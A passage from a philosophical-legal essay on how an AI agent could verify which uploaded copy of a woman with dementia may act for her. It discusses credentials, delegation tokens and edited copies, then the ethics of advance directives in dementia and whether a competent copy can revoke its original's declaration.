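A description based on history can also exclude a copy that Ada would have welcomed. Suppose surgeons come to prefer replacing neurons one at a time with artificial ones. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that this method and scan-and-copy are equivalent for identity, though many writers think only gradual replacement preserves the person. If Wiley and Koene are right, Ada has little reason to insist on either method. She still needs to identify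 a particular procedure and date, because "an upload of me" could describe any number of programs.

### Testing for likeness

Yampolskiy suggests testing a copied mind by having the original question it by text about preferences, secrets and recent dreams. Alternatively, a third person asks both the same questions and compares their answers. The examiner should avoid questions such as whether the copy is hungry, because a mind in a body and a mind on a computer would answer them differently. Yampolskiy intends the test for the moment after copying, before the copy has learned anything new.

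Ada would therefore have had to question B on the day the company started it, and let any outside examiner hear her secrets. She cannot usefully repeat the test now, because dementia has made her forget some of the answers. The declaration would also need a similarity threshold.

Even a perfect score shows only likeness, which several copies can have at once. An unedited fork of B would pass whenever B did. C might fail if the examiner asked about risk, unless C had learned what B would say. The Bitcoin essay describes a "personalized Turing test", a conversation that only the revived owner could get through, and a way to cheat on it. An attacker could run an isolated simulation of the owner, collect its answers and switch it off. C's backers could do the same with a hidden fork of B.

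### One entry per person

A register would list each eligible copy with its public key. The AI agent would look up the entry, confirm it was still current, and check the signature on the message. Arbel and colleagues, who propose a register for AI systems, expect each check to take a tenth to a third of a second. Vetting applicants before registering them would take much longer and cost more.

Online services face a simpler version of this problem when they try to keep out bots. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a credential in which the issuer certifies that it believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from it. This limits each human being to one credential per issuer. With copies, the issuer would have to decide whether a copy is the same person as the original. If B is Ada, the issuer must turn B away, because Ada already has a credential. If B is a new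 person, then so are C and every later fork, and their credentials do not show which of them speaks for Ada. C could also apply to a different issuer.

Existing methods of checking applicants would not help much in identifying the authorised copy. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes two blockchain systems, one called Idena that gives participants a Turing test and one called Humanode that scans their faces. Two forks could take Idena's test at the same moment, and neither has a face of its own for Humanode to scan.

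Ada's register should have a single entry, which can be transferred but not duplicated, for the copy entitled to act for her. The danger is that the first registration could go to the wrong copy. If C applied before B and was accepted, the AI agent would go on confirming C's authority for years.

### Asking someone Ada trusts

If Ada names a judge, the AI agent only has to check that the judge's decision is genuine and still in force. The judge can read B's log, question B and hear from C. Each decision takes time and probably involves a fee, so Ada could not ask for one on every instruction. The judge may also die, make a mistake or have something to gain from the outcome.

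*Ensuring Your Second Life with Bitcoin* relies on people for a similar reason. No "Proof of Life protocol" exists that could release money automatically when its owner returns. Software cannot detect the return on its own, so somebody has to report it. The essay recommends a professionally managed trust, and also spreading the money across many legal and technical arrangements because most may fail.

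Ada has less need to scatter her property, but she could combine the methods. The judge could examine B's history, test B while Ada was still well, and then register B with a key in its chip. The AI agent would then check a signature each time and refer the matter back to the judge only when something looked wrong. C would have to deceive the judge or get at the chip, which is harder than remembering a password.

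### Recording who authorised whom

The AI agent also has to prove to a bank that it acts for someone entitled to instruct it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how it could do this with three digital tokens, all of which the bank can verify. Ada logs in through a provider, such as the company behind a "sign in with Google" button, and gets a token identifying her. She registers the AI agent, which has a second token describing it. She then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and states what the AI agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether she has withdrawn it.

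The token identifying Ada is the kind that websites already use for everyday logins. If B logs in to her account, the bank will see "Ada", and a valid chain of permission will start from the wrong person. B should have its own account, so that one token records that Ada authorised B and another that B authorised the AI agent. IETF's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), a draft internet standard, covers such chains among AI agents. Each step must stay within the user's original permission and limit what the next AI agent can do. If B asked a fork to collect prices, a similar chain could show that the fork was B's and had no power to buy.

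Expiry dates protect Ada only if someone can renew the permission. She cannot do this reliably once she has dementia, so the judge might renew it each year after checking on B. But if somebody edits B in the second week, the edited copy could keep its authority for most of the year. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a stricter system that checks authority against an up-to-date record each time someone relies on it, then issues a single-use credential. The system also sets aside part of any spending limit before a payment goes through, so two forks that shared a limit of $10,000 could not each spend all of it at the same moment.

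South and colleagues acknowledge that these systems may require users to sign in separately to each service and could let the login provider track what users' AI agents do. They also warn against relying on permissions written in ordinary language. An AI system can translate such permissions into exact rules for the user to approve, but the user may miss a mistake. "B may not transfer the house" is fairly easy to translate, but "No edited copy may act for me" is harder because the computer enforcing it would need a definition of an edit.

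A valid token may also rest on an invalid grant. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show technical authorisation but not whether anyone validly granted the legal authority behind it. Ada's signature would still pass every check if she had already lost capacity when she signed.

### The same account, a different mind

B will probably change servers and keys many times over the years, and the AI agent must still recognise it each time. *SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents login software that gives every human and every long-lived AI system a permanent identity record. The record stays the same when keys change or an AI system moves to another machine. Nobody may reuse the identifier of a retired record, so a later fork could not claim B's past by taking its identifier.

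Wang and colleagues caution that their software can record that events before and after a move belong to the same identity, but does not establish whether the memory, model and behaviour still amount to the same mind. If somebody edited B overnight, B could still log in the next morning under the same record. If somebody forked B, both forks could claim that record, and an administrator would have to give it to one of them and open a new one for the other.

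SoulAuth also separates logging in from having permission. A successful login identifies B, but the AI agent must still check Ada's declaration to learn what B may do. Wang and colleagues worry most about a valid proof being credited to the wrong subject. An attacker can cause this without stealing B's private key by adding the attacker's own public key to B's record, which makes the attacker's signatures appear to be B's. Ada should therefore require the judge's approval for any change of key, since whoever controls the keys can probably get at the house.

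The released software only partly follows its own design. It passed 61 checks on this but did not meet nine others. Some records of past events still refer to a human user's account instead of the permanent identity. If Ada and B had shared an account, such a record might not show which of them had agreed to a sale.

### Corporations that act through a certificate

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose making the certificate decisive. They think "thin" identification, which only traces an action to the human behind it, is not enough, because an owner cannot watch everything an AI system does, just as Wal-Mart cannot watch every employee. They conclude that the law should be able to penalise AI systems directly. This requires "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved.

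This is difficult for reasons that would also apply to B. Two copies of an AI system may each keep a different part of the original's psychology. Developers can replace a system's parts until nothing of the original is left. Outsiders have to guess at a system's goals from its behaviour.

Arbel and colleagues want to avoid these puzzles by creating an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, owned by humans and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court, but it would legally act only when an AI system presented its digital certificate. The system holding the master key could issue limited tokens to others. In one example, an AI system makes seventeen copies of itself and lets one inspect network settings and another spend up to $100. A bank would check the token and would not need to know whether it was dealing with one AI system or seventeen.

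They expect thick identity to emerge from self-interest. An A-corp's money pays for the computing that keeps its managers running, so a keyholder that gives control to a system with different goals may lose everything. Careful keyholders will share control only with systems that have the same goals, and A-corps with careless keyholders will run out of money. Each surviving A-corp should then behave as if it had a single set of goals. This prediction concerns a kind of company that does not exist yet, and it depends on AI systems judging one another's goals fairly well.

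Even exact copies might not trust each other. An AI system that wants animals to have better lives can safely share control with a copy that wants the same, but if it wants to be the one who improves their lives, the copy is a rival. B wants B to keep running, and an unedited fork of B would want the fork to keep running. They could agree about Ada's house and still compete for the money for servers.

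Much of this system would be useful to Ada even without the corporation. B could have a token to pay her carers up to a monthly limit but no token to sell the house. Signed records would show which token somebody had used, and the judge could cancel one token without affecting the others. The AI agent could do its job without deciding who Ada was. The proposal requires the corporation to have human owners, however. Ada could own it now, but her heirs would own it after her death unless the law had by then recognised B as human.

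However, the proposal removes the protection people normally have of being able to disown a forged signature. Arbel and colleagues accept that a keyholder who gives broad access to the wrong AI system would have no legal remedy, because AI systems would have no legal identity outside the A-corp. The corporation also could not argue that one of its systems had exceeded its authority. If C obtained B's certificate and sold the house, the sale would count as the corporation's own. Ada might be able to sue the people behind C, but B could not complain that an impostor had signed.

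That harshness is meant to make keyholders careful. Letting careless ones fail may be acceptable when the business is a vending machine, but Ada could lose her only house. A certificate would also keep working after somebody edited the copy that held it, giving authority to a mind she had tried to exclude. She would do better to treat the certificate as evidence of authority that the judge can suspend. Small payments could go through at once, while a sale of the house would wait thirty days for objections. Buyers would dislike the delay, but it would give B time to report a stolen key.

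### Drafting a rule against edited copies

The judge still needs a rule about when an edit disqualifies a copy. Ada might write:

> A copy may not instruct my AI agent if anyone has deliberately changed the copy's memories, values or abilities since my scan of 3 March. A copy that has changed only by learning from experience remains eligible.

This excludes C, as she intended. But suppose a storage fault destroys B's memories of Ada's brother, and the company restores them from a backup. This repair deliberately changes B's memories, so B loses its authority. Ada could make an exception for restoring an earlier state, but that would also allow the company to restore all of B from last year's backup. B would then lose a year of its life, including anything it had learned about what Ada now needed.

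She might allow small edits instead. Yampolskiy imagines copying a mind and changing its favourite number from N to N+1, which on a strict view produces a different mind. Hardly anyone would take the house from B over that, so some tolerance is necessary. But if the rule allows a small change each month, B could have C's appetite for risk after ten years without ever breaking it. Comparing B with the original scan each time would catch the accumulated change, but it would also count everything B had learned, so B might fail without anyone having edited it.

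B may also want the company to edit out a constant fear of being switched off, much as Ada might have taken medicine for anxiety. The clause would then penalise B for getting help. If Ada exempted edits that a copy asked for, C could claim to have asked for its own, and it might sincerely approve of the edit once it had been made. The judge would need a request that the copy had made before the edit, kept in a record that nobody could alter afterwards.

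Learning is the hardest case. Suppose B reads about investment for several years and becomes as willing to gamble as C. The clause disqualifies C but not B, although both put Ada's savings at equal risk. Someone could even choose B's reading to bring about this change. Yampolskiy notes that, at the extreme, even learning a new fact makes someone a different mind. Drink, stress or lack of sleep can also change people temporarily, but they still own their property.

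Ada may still have a reason to treat learning differently from editing. While learning, B could question what it read, discuss it with Ada and change its mind, whereas the edit gave C no such chance. But if she is worried about the gambling itself, she should limit what any copy may do with her savings. A rule against risky investments would bind both B and C, and the AI agent could apply it without knowing how either came to like risk.

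For edits themselves, the clause could rely on something a machine can detect and leave the harder decision to a person:

> A copy's authority is suspended if anyone, including the copy itself, alters its stored memories, values or abilities other than by letting it run and learn. My judge may restore that authority after comparing the copy with its last unaltered state, and must consider whether the change was a repair or one the copy had requested beforehand. During the suspension, the copy may only pay my ordinary bills.

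The AI agent would now only have to check the log for changes made from outside B's normal running, or by B to its own file. Each small edit would go to the judge, who could keep a running total. The agent would still miss any change that nobody logged, and if a copy could rewrite itself as part of its normal running, it would be hard to tell editing from learning. B might also wait weeks for a decision after a harmless repair, but Ada's carers would still get paid.

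## The dementia dispute over whether earlier wishes bind

Dementia has probably changed Ada's memories and values more than the edit changed C's. The clause against edited copies still does not apply to her, because it covers only deliberate changes to a copy. Whether anything she signed at 60 can bind her now is a separate question. Doctors and courts already face it when a patient with dementia wants something she once refused in writing, so there are real cases to learn from.

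Ada's declaration gave her upload authority but left out what should happen if she fell ill and disagreed with it. Suppose she had added a sentence:

> If I lose the capacity to decide where I live, my upload's decision about my house prevails, even if I object at the time.

Ada can no longer follow what a sale would involve. Every morning she tells her carer that she wants to stay, and B tells the AI agent to sell. (B and C are both competent, so whether Ada's old instructions bind them is a different problem.)

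### Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik got to know an Alzheimer's patient called Margo. She listened to the same songs over and over, enjoyed reading and painting, and could not remember her carers' names. Firlik called her one of the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin then imagined that, years before her illness, Margo had asked that nobody prolong her life if she developed dementia. *The problem of value change* (Sergeant, 2024) retells this addition. In the usual version, she now has pneumonia, and antibiotics would probably save her. Dworkin thought her doctors should withhold them.

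Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, begins with the more general question of why we respect choices that are bad for the person making them. One answer, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests best. He rejects it because we let people smoke even when they agree that they would be better off stopping, and we let a patient turn down treatment so that someone needier can have it. He prefers the integrity view, on which autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions, even if they do it badly.

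On the evidentiary view, Margo's old request counts for little, because she was guessing about a condition she had never experienced. On the integrity view, autonomy protects that request because it was a decision about the shape of her whole life. Her present wishes lack this protection if she has lost the general ability to run her life by a coherent set of values. Others must still act in her best interests, but they need not obey her. Dworkin calls the continuing force of the earlier decision "precedent autonomy".

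Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, whatever he may say later. If the man is in his right mind and pleads for blood as he is dying, Dworkin would give it to him, because he has changed his mind. But if the accident that made the transfusion necessary also left him temporarily deranged, Dworkin thinks that giving him the blood he demands would violate his autonomy, provided he would later recover and be appalled. Since the man wants the blood at the time, anyone who withholds it must be relying on his earlier decision, not on a guess about his present wishes.

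The step from the Witness to Margo is open to doubt because he would regret the transfusion for the rest of his life, whereas she would never regret the antibiotics. Dworkin replies that regret cannot be what matters, since we would give blood to a sane man who begged for it even if we knew he would be sorry tomorrow. But that shows only that future regret does not override a competent choice. Regret could still be what justifies overruling an incompetent one, in which case the Witness example would not support letting Margo die.

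Dworkin also argued, in his later book *Life's Dominion*, that following the request would be better for Margo herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains his distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are in enjoying things and avoiding misery, and they end when the enjoyment does. Satisfying a woman's childhood wish to play with dolls, for example, doesn't benefit her if she no longer enjoys them. Critical interests are in something happening, whether or not one experiences it. A sailor may care about his wooden boat, and it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thought that Margo's interest in avoiding a life with dementia was critical, was still hers, and outweighed her pleasure in songs and painting.

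Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, reports the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins's objection that nothing can be good for Margo now unless it improves her experience or she values it now. Hawkins argues that dying of pneumonia meets neither condition. There may be other reasons to follow the request, but Hawkins denies that doing so would benefit Margo.

Dworkin's view would give B only limited help, because he insists on an actual past decision that contemplated the patient's present situation. Without the added sentence, B might know better than anyone alive that the old Ada would have sold, but Dworkin would answer that she never decided to. With the sentence, he would presumably let B sell over Ada's present objections. Even then, Ada decided only who should choose, so it would be safer if she had also mentioned moving to a care home.

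### If the patient is somebody else

The law professor Rebecca Dresser objects that Margo may not be the woman who made the request. In the account of her argument in *Research Advance Directives* (Hart, 2025), a directive has authority only if its author and the patient are the same person, which requires psychological continuity, meaning that memory and mental capacities persist. She argues that dementia breaks this continuity, so the patient is a new person and the directive is one person's order about another person's treatment. According to *Descendants and Advance Directives*, Allen Buchanan named this "the slavery argument" and David DeGrazia named it "the someone-else problem".

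Dresser draws on Parfit, though Parfit's claim about what matters in survival does not by itself imply that Margo is a new person. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the worst dementia, but conceded that many of his conclusions would fail if it did not.

Defenders of directives usually appeal to how people treat the sick. Pope, Brodoff and colleagues (2025), in *New VSED Advance Directive*, point out that a family whose uncle had dementia holds one memorial service for him, not two, and visited him in the nursing home because he was still their uncle. Hart cites the researcher Pia Kontos, who spent eight months with 13 people with Alzheimer's in a Canadian care home and found that most kept their own ways of dressing, dancing and gesturing. One severely impaired woman, Molly, always made sure she was wearing her pearl necklace. In another study, people recognised themselves in photographs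 after forgetting that anyone had taken their picture a few minutes earlier. Hart concludes that a person persists in bodily habits as well as in memory.

This makes Dresser's third step seem hasty. It also makes it harder to justify enforcing a directive against a protesting patient, because the more of Molly remains, the less reason there is to ignore what she wants.

Rutenkröger (2025), in *Navigating Dementia and Delirium*, accepts for the sake of argument that dementia turns Margo 1 into Margo 2. Pneumonia often causes delirium, which alters the mind far more abruptly than dementia. If a drastic mental change creates a new person, the delirious patient is Margo 3, and antibiotics given for the sake of the contented Margo 2 may only keep a frightened Margo 3 alive. Rutenkröger concludes that Margo 1's directive should prevail, partly because she owned the body first. But delirium can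 pass within hours or days, and hardly anyone thinks a relative who recovers from it was a different person while confused. The example works better as a reason to doubt that drastic mental change creates a new person than as a reason to follow the directive.

Buchanan (1988), in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*, argues that severe dementia destroys some of the preconditions for being a person, so there is no second person whose rights the directive could violate. He and Dan Brock later suggested that the earlier person has something like a property right over what remains, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. The comparison is uncomfortable because a patient with severe dementia, unlike a corpse, may still enjoy music. The argument also leaves out patients in the middle stages of dementia, who are plainly still persons. For them, Buchanan and Brock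 accept that a directive would lose its authority if the patient really were someone new.

Jeff McMahan holds that Margo is the same individual throughout, but that her earlier and later selves have little reason to care about each other because so few psychological ties connect them. He still sides with the earlier self, whose interests belong to the longer and richer part of her life. Byers thinks McMahan undervalues the happiness of someone he describes as "barely there at all".

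Ada's lawyer should be wary of Dresser's argument. If Ada is no longer the woman who signed at 60, the added sentence cannot bind her, but she also cannot claim to have bought the house. An ordinary patient can ignore this difficulty because nobody else claims to be the person who signed. B does, and on a psychological account of identity B has the better case, since B remembers signing and still has most of the signer's values. Ada would do better to insist that she is the same woman and look for another objection to the added sentence. Sergeant notes that law and medicine already treat people with dementia as the same people they were before.

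### If the patient still has values

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Agnieszka Jaworska objects to Dworkin's view without relying on a claim about personal identity. She disputes his claims that patients like Margo can no longer form critical interests and no longer have the capacity for autonomy. Dworkin understood that capacity as a combination of two abilities, having convictions and acting on them in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease often damages the second long before the first. Someone with no short-term memory may be unable to plan an afternoon and still believe firmly that families should stick together.

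One of Jaworska's examples is a patient who no longer knew what day it was, retained nothing new and got lost on the way to the bathroom. She volunteered for a research study because she thought she should help "her fellow man". Jaworska argues that the values of such a patient should guide her care even when they conflict with her earlier ones, and that other people can do the planning she can't.

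Seana Shiffrin sets an even lower standard. She thinks that controlling one's own experience by making choices deserves protection even if no deeper values lie behind them. Dworkin's defenders can reasonably answer that choosing between two puddings matters less than acting on a conviction. But the pudding still matters to the person eating it, and such choices may be most of what someone in late dementia has left.

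Margo is a borderline case because it is unclear whether she values painting or just likes it. Sergeant thinks that pursuing something regularly and treating it as important could be enough to count as valuing it. Karin Jongsma and her colleagues distinguish preferences, which rest on values developed over time, from wishes, which come and go. They doubt that people with dementia have more than wishes. Sergeant replies that they build long-term memory into the definition of a value, and cites studies in which carers helped patients work out what they cared about by talking it through.

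To treat Ada as Jaworska recommends, an AI agent would have to find out why she wants to stay. If she says that her brother planted the pear tree and that a family should look after its own house, she is expressing a conviction, and the AI agent should keep the house and find her more help at home. If she is merely upset by suitcases, Jaworska's argument gives less support to her wish to stay, although B would still have to count the unhappiness that moving would cause her. The AI agent would need to ask without suggesting the answer, which is difficult with someone who is eager to please.

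Jaworska also argues, in an unpublished paper that her encyclopedia entry describes, that the stakes on each side matter even when the patient is no longer a person in the philosophical sense. In her view, a few years of senility can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life story, while the patient stands to lose everything. Nobody proposes to let Ada die, so she has less to lose than Margo. But almost everything she still enjoys is in that house, and her choice of a decision-maker at 60 was at most a minor part of her life story.

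### If nobody could have known

A directive's author may also be badly placed to judge what dementia will be like. Dresser makes this point separately from her argument about identity. Emily Walsh develops it in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, where she describes dementia as a transformative experience that changes people's preferences in ways they can't predict. She observes that philosophers have mostly favoured the preferences patients had at the onset of the disease, while clinicians favour the ones patients express later, and she argues that the philosophers' view is inadequate.

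Vulliermet and Kenis (2024), in *That was just your life*, use the film *Still Alice* to show how a person's earlier wishes can conflict with her later interests. A linguistics professor with early Alzheimer's records a video telling her later self to end her life. She comes across it just after cooking and helping her daughter rehearse a play over a video call. She tries to follow the instructions, but her carer arrives and she forgets what she was doing. Some viewers will be sorry that her plan failed and others relieved. Vulliermet and Kenis argue that people writing directives are often influenced by a popular picture of dementia as a monster that destroys its victims, although the disease takes many forms and some are much milder.

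Many people who write directives know something about dementia. One was a nurse who had watched patients linger with Alzheimer's for years. But she had only observed the disease, and people who observe a disability commonly expect it to be worse than those who live with it find it to be. Someone who dreads needing a wheelchair, for example, may find that life in one is perfectly good.

*On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* responds to the wheelchair comparison by arguing that the wheelchair user assesses her new situation and revises her opinion of it, which someone with severe dementia cannot do. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh makes the same point with the biblical story of Saul, who persecuted Christians until he was converted and became Paul. Paul revoked Saul's values, whereas a patient with dementia has lost her earlier values without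 revoking them.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who claims that Margo has learned better, but a prediction about her life can be false even if she can't judge that life herself. If she refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, and she is happy, then she was wrong, and her doctors can see that even if she can't. Other people write directives that don't depend on such a prediction. The lawyer Norman Cantor does not want to live with dementia even contentedly, because he cares how people will remember him, so later cheerfulness would not show that he had made a mistake.

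The strength of Walsh's objection therefore depends on the author's reasons, and a sensible author would write them down. If Ada had explained that her upload should decide because she expected to be lonely and frightened at home, her evident contentment there would be a reason to disregard the sentence. If she had written that she did not want her nephew to spend ten years looking after her, her contentment would not be a reason to disregard it, at least while he was still looking after her.

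### Losing values and choosing them

In *Losing Rather than Choosing* (2020), Jongsma accepts that patients with dementia may seem to care about different things from before, but denies that this should count against what they wrote earlier. She distinguishes losing values from choosing to change them. Her example is an athlete who loses the ability to run in an accident, decides to stop caring about running, and finds other things to value. A patient with dementia may seem to have done the same, but she did not choose what to forget, so Jongsma argues that the values that happen to remain should not take priority.

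Sergeant first answers that we don't choose many of our values. They come from parents, schools, and the people we happen to meet. We respect them anyway because the person who holds them affirms them.

Sergeant's second answer is a story about a 60-year-old teacher called Carl. As a teenager he helped to look after his grandmother, who had dementia and eventually stopped recognising him. Carl tells his doctor that he wants no life-extending care if he ever stops recognising the people he loves. A few years later a car crash damages his memory. He forgets his grandmother's illness, and when his doctor reminds him of his instructions, he says that recognising relatives no longer seems important to him. He did not choose to forget this, yet it would be very strange to hold him to the old instructions.

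In the second version there is no crash, and Carl develops Alzheimer's. He again forgets what happened to his grandmother. He chats with other patients, listens to the birds, reads the newspaper, and says that life is simpler but that he has learned to enjoy what he has left. Sergeant thinks Carl's present values should count here too.

The crash version refutes the claim that an unchosen change can never matter. It doesn't establish the same conclusion for the second version, because Carl can still make medical decisions after the crash and could revoke his instructions. Jongsma could drop the point about choosing and say that what mattered was capacity. Sergeant anticipates this reply and argues that autonomy is a matter of degree, since people can understand and control a decision to varying extents. We listen to young children about their treatment without letting them decide it. That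 seems right, but it supports giving Carl's present values some weight, whereas Sergeant wants them to prevail for as long as anyone can still discern them.

In practice, Sergeant would have someone who knows the patient work out what he would want now if he could reason and express himself well enough to decide. For Carl, the answer depends on how much of his mind we imagine restoring. He would probably want to live if he regained only his ability to weigh decisions, but he might renew his instructions if he also regained his memories of his grandmother. Sergeant imagines restoring only the ability, and an opponent could ask why the memories should stay lost.

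The disagreement affects whether B would be a good substitute decision-maker for Ada. A review that Hart cites found that human relatives were wrong about what a patient would have wanted about a third of the time. B should do far better, because it remembers being Ada at the time of the scan. If the task is to reconstruct her earlier judgment, as Jongsma would presumably want, B may be a better choice than any relative. On Sergeant's approach, the carer who has breakfast with Ada every day would be a better choice than B, because the carer knows Ada as she is now. If B wanted the role, it would have to spend time with her and be willing to set its own memories aside.

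### Revoking a directive and changing one's mind

The 2025 defence of directives by Pope and colleagues accompanies a form that people can use to refuse food and drink in late dementia, including food a carer offers by hand. The difficulty is that a patient who has signed it may later open her mouth for the spoon or reach for a glass.

Pope and colleagues argue that she has not revoked the directive, because to do so she would have to understand what it is and that she is cancelling it. They also argue that she has not changed her mind in the everyday sense, because thirst is neither a new belief about living with advanced dementia nor a new attitude towards it. They don't accept everything Dworkin claimed for critical interests, but they think that a choice she made carefully, based on her values, reflects who she is more than a momentary wish for a drink does.

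Keeping these questions apart stops carers from treating a gesture as a legal act. But it doesn't show that they should follow the directive, since a document can remain in force and still be cruel to carry out. *Toward a Humane Death with Dementia* argues that under an earlier proposal of the same kind, the frail patient suffers for the sake of her former self's autonomy, with no idea why nobody offers her food and water any more. Pope and colleagues admit that the conflict is serious and that nobody can definitively solve it. On their form, the signer says in advance what carers should do, and one option is to give her just enough food and water to prevent hunger and thirst.

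They also have a practical argument, which may be their best. Cindy was a palliative care doctor whose parents had both died with severe dementia. After developing early-onset Alzheimer's, she chose to die in 2022, while she could still decide. A woman called Jane had done the same in 2020. Both gave up time they expected to enjoy. Pope and colleagues think people do this partly because they fear nobody will honour a directive later. If so, a rule that always favours the later patient would shorten some lives.

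Something similar could happen with property. If Ada believed that her objections at 80 would defeat her plans, she might sell the house at 65 or sign it over to a trust, and give up control while she could still run her own affairs.

When Ada says that she wants to stay, she revokes the added sentence only if she remembers it and means to cancel it. She may still have changed her mind, because her remark is about the house that the sentence covers, whereas a person who drinks because she is thirsty expresses no opinion about dementia. If Ada told her carer, "I know I wanted the computer to decide, but that was silly", she would have a new attitude to the arrangement itself, even if she failed a test of her capacity to sell property. Pope and colleagues would then have to argue that her earlier choice counts for more because it was more carefully considered. Her two choices would differ less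 in that respect than a life plan differs from a decision to drink a glass of water.

### Sovereign and supplemental directives

Hart suggests that not every directive needs to override the person's present wishes. He calls a directive sovereign if it prevails whenever the "person of a lifetime", who wrote it, disagrees with the "person of the moment", who is now subject to it. A supplemental directive instead adds weight to what the person of the moment already wants.

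His own interest is in medical research. Many people with Alzheimer's would like to take part in trials, but researchers turn them away because they cannot give informed consent. A research directive would let them consent in advance. If the patient is still willing when the trial begins, her earlier consent and present willingness together are enough. If she is unwilling, nobody may use the directive to make her take part.

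Hart thinks that directives about medical treatment have to be sovereign, because by the time they apply the patient can no longer express any opinion. That is true of someone in a coma, but Margo, the patient in this dispute, can talk.

Someone drafting a declaration can still use the distinction to make it sovereign on some matters and supplemental on others. Ada could give her upload, B, the last word on her investments, which she will not be able to follow and may not miss. For her home, she could let B sell the house and arrange a move only if she seems willing to go, even though her consent would no longer be legally valid. She may keep refusing after the house has become dangerous for her, so she might add an exception for serious harm and name somebody other than B to decide when it applies.

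### What the law has chosen

Dutch law comes closest to Dworkin's view. It allows doctors to perform euthanasia based on a written request made before the patient lost capacity. In one case a doctor sedated a woman with Alzheimer's, who partly resisted, and then ended her life as she had asked in her directive. The Dutch Supreme Court cleared the doctor in 2020. Sergeant writes that, until recently, the Royal Dutch Medical Association's guidelines required such patients to confirm their request before euthanasia.

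The ruling does not settle what should happen to Margo. People widely believed that the Dutch patient was suffering severely, so her condition and her directive both supported euthanasia. Dutch law also requires the doctor to be satisfied that the patient's suffering is unbearable, and Margo is enjoying herself. Margo's request to go without antibiotics is a refusal of treatment, which most jurisdictions handle separately from euthanasia.

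Quebec has accepted advance requests for euthanasia since October 2024. Pope and colleagues describe them as mainly for people determined to avoid late-stage dementia. No American state allows advance requests. The states that permit assisted dying require the patient to be terminally ill, to have capacity and to ask at the time.

American patients can refuse treatment in advance, and in most states a gesture they make after losing capacity has no legal effect. But that doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry out the refusal. In Oregon, Nora Harris had signed a directive against life-prolonging measures and authorized her husband to refuse tube feeding for her. When he asked her care home to stop spoon-feeding her, it declined, and a court supported the home because state law required it to offer residents meals and help with eating. In British Columbia, Margot Bentley, a former nurse, had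 asked for "no nourishment or liquids" if she became incurably ill. Her daughters spent years trying to get her nursing home and the courts to follow that request, but failed.

Pope and colleagues blame the wording in both cases. Neither woman had mentioned hand feeding, and Bentley had not said what carers should do if she went on opening her mouth and swallowing. Ada's added sentence is more specific, since it expressly covers her objecting, but it does not specify what should happen if she becomes distressed or locks the door when the buyers come.

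All these cases concern a patient's body, and the right to refuse treatment rests largely on the idea that nobody else may interfere with that body. This right gives B no authority to sell a house. If B held a lasting power of attorney in England, it would have to act in Ada's best interests, whatever she had written.

Property law can also hold people to their earlier wishes more strictly than medical law does. If Ada had put her house in a trust at 60 and told the trustee to sell it when she lost capacity, the trustee would normally have to sell it even if she then wanted to stay. Dworkin treated property instructions and medical directives alike. He thought that precedent autonomy also supported a person who directs that, if she becomes demented, her property should go to charity instead of paying for her care. Losing a house is less serious than losing one's life, but when Ada has to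 leave hers, she may not remember why she once thought selling it was a good idea.

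## Whether a declaration binds a competent copy that disagrees

Ada may not remember why she wanted the house sold, but B remembers everything she decided before the scan, and can now argue with it. Suppose she had also written this:

> No copy of me may sell my house while I am living in it.

B remembers writing that sentence and fully understands it, but has since concluded that it was a mistake, because Ada keeps falling on the stairs.

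The arguments about dementia are little help here because B, the copy that disagrees, is competent and still psychologically connected to the person who signed the declaration. Dworkin would let an earlier decision overrule only someone who can no longer run her own life, and Dresser's doubts arise when illness has broken that connection between the patient and the person who wrote the directive.

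Margo's doctors also had only one patient, and they had to choose between what she wanted at two different times. Ada's AI agent has three claimants who all want something now, and one of them may be Ada herself, in good health. If the company starts B while Ada is well, anyone can ask her what she meant, and B's disagreement matters no more than her nephew's would. Whether the declaration binds B becomes a difficult question when Ada falls ill or dies.

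Unlike a nephew left out of a will, C, whom Ada meant to exclude, remembers choosing the wording that excludes it, and it can say that it has since changed its mind.

### The revocation dilemma

B's case against the sentence can be set out in six steps:

1. B is competent, and B is either Ada or somebody else.
2. A competent person can cancel an instruction about her own affairs, even one that she called permanent.
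3. So if B is Ada, B can cancel the sentence, and so can any other copy that is Ada.
4. Nobody can put another competent person under an obligation merely by signing a document.
5. So if B is somebody else, the sentence never bound B.
6. Either way, the sentence does not bind B once B rejects it.

On the strict view of identity, at most one claimant is Ada, so at most one can cancel anything. But if the law treated several copies as one person, as Rothblatt proposes, each of them would have that power, so B could cancel a rule and another copy could restore it an hour later.

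An example in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supports step 2. A general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. Later he tells them to disregard the first order and retreat. Parfit thinks the troops should retreat, because nobody can make an order permanent just by saying in it that it is permanent.

Philosophers have long argued over whether people can bind themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* traces the puzzle to Hobbes, who held that a sovereign able to repeal a law whenever he likes is not subject to it. G. A. Cohen replied that a lawmaker is bound by his own law until he repeals it. If Cohen is right, signing a contract of sale does not itself cancel the sentence. B has to cancel it first, which at least gives the AI agent some warning.

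Yuliya Kanygina would add that careless decisions don't release anyone. Her example is Linda, a diabetic who tells herself that a slice or two of cake can do no harm. Similarly, if B cancelled the sentence in a panic about its server bill, the cancellation might not count. These replies narrow step 2, but B is still free to cancel after calm and informed thought.
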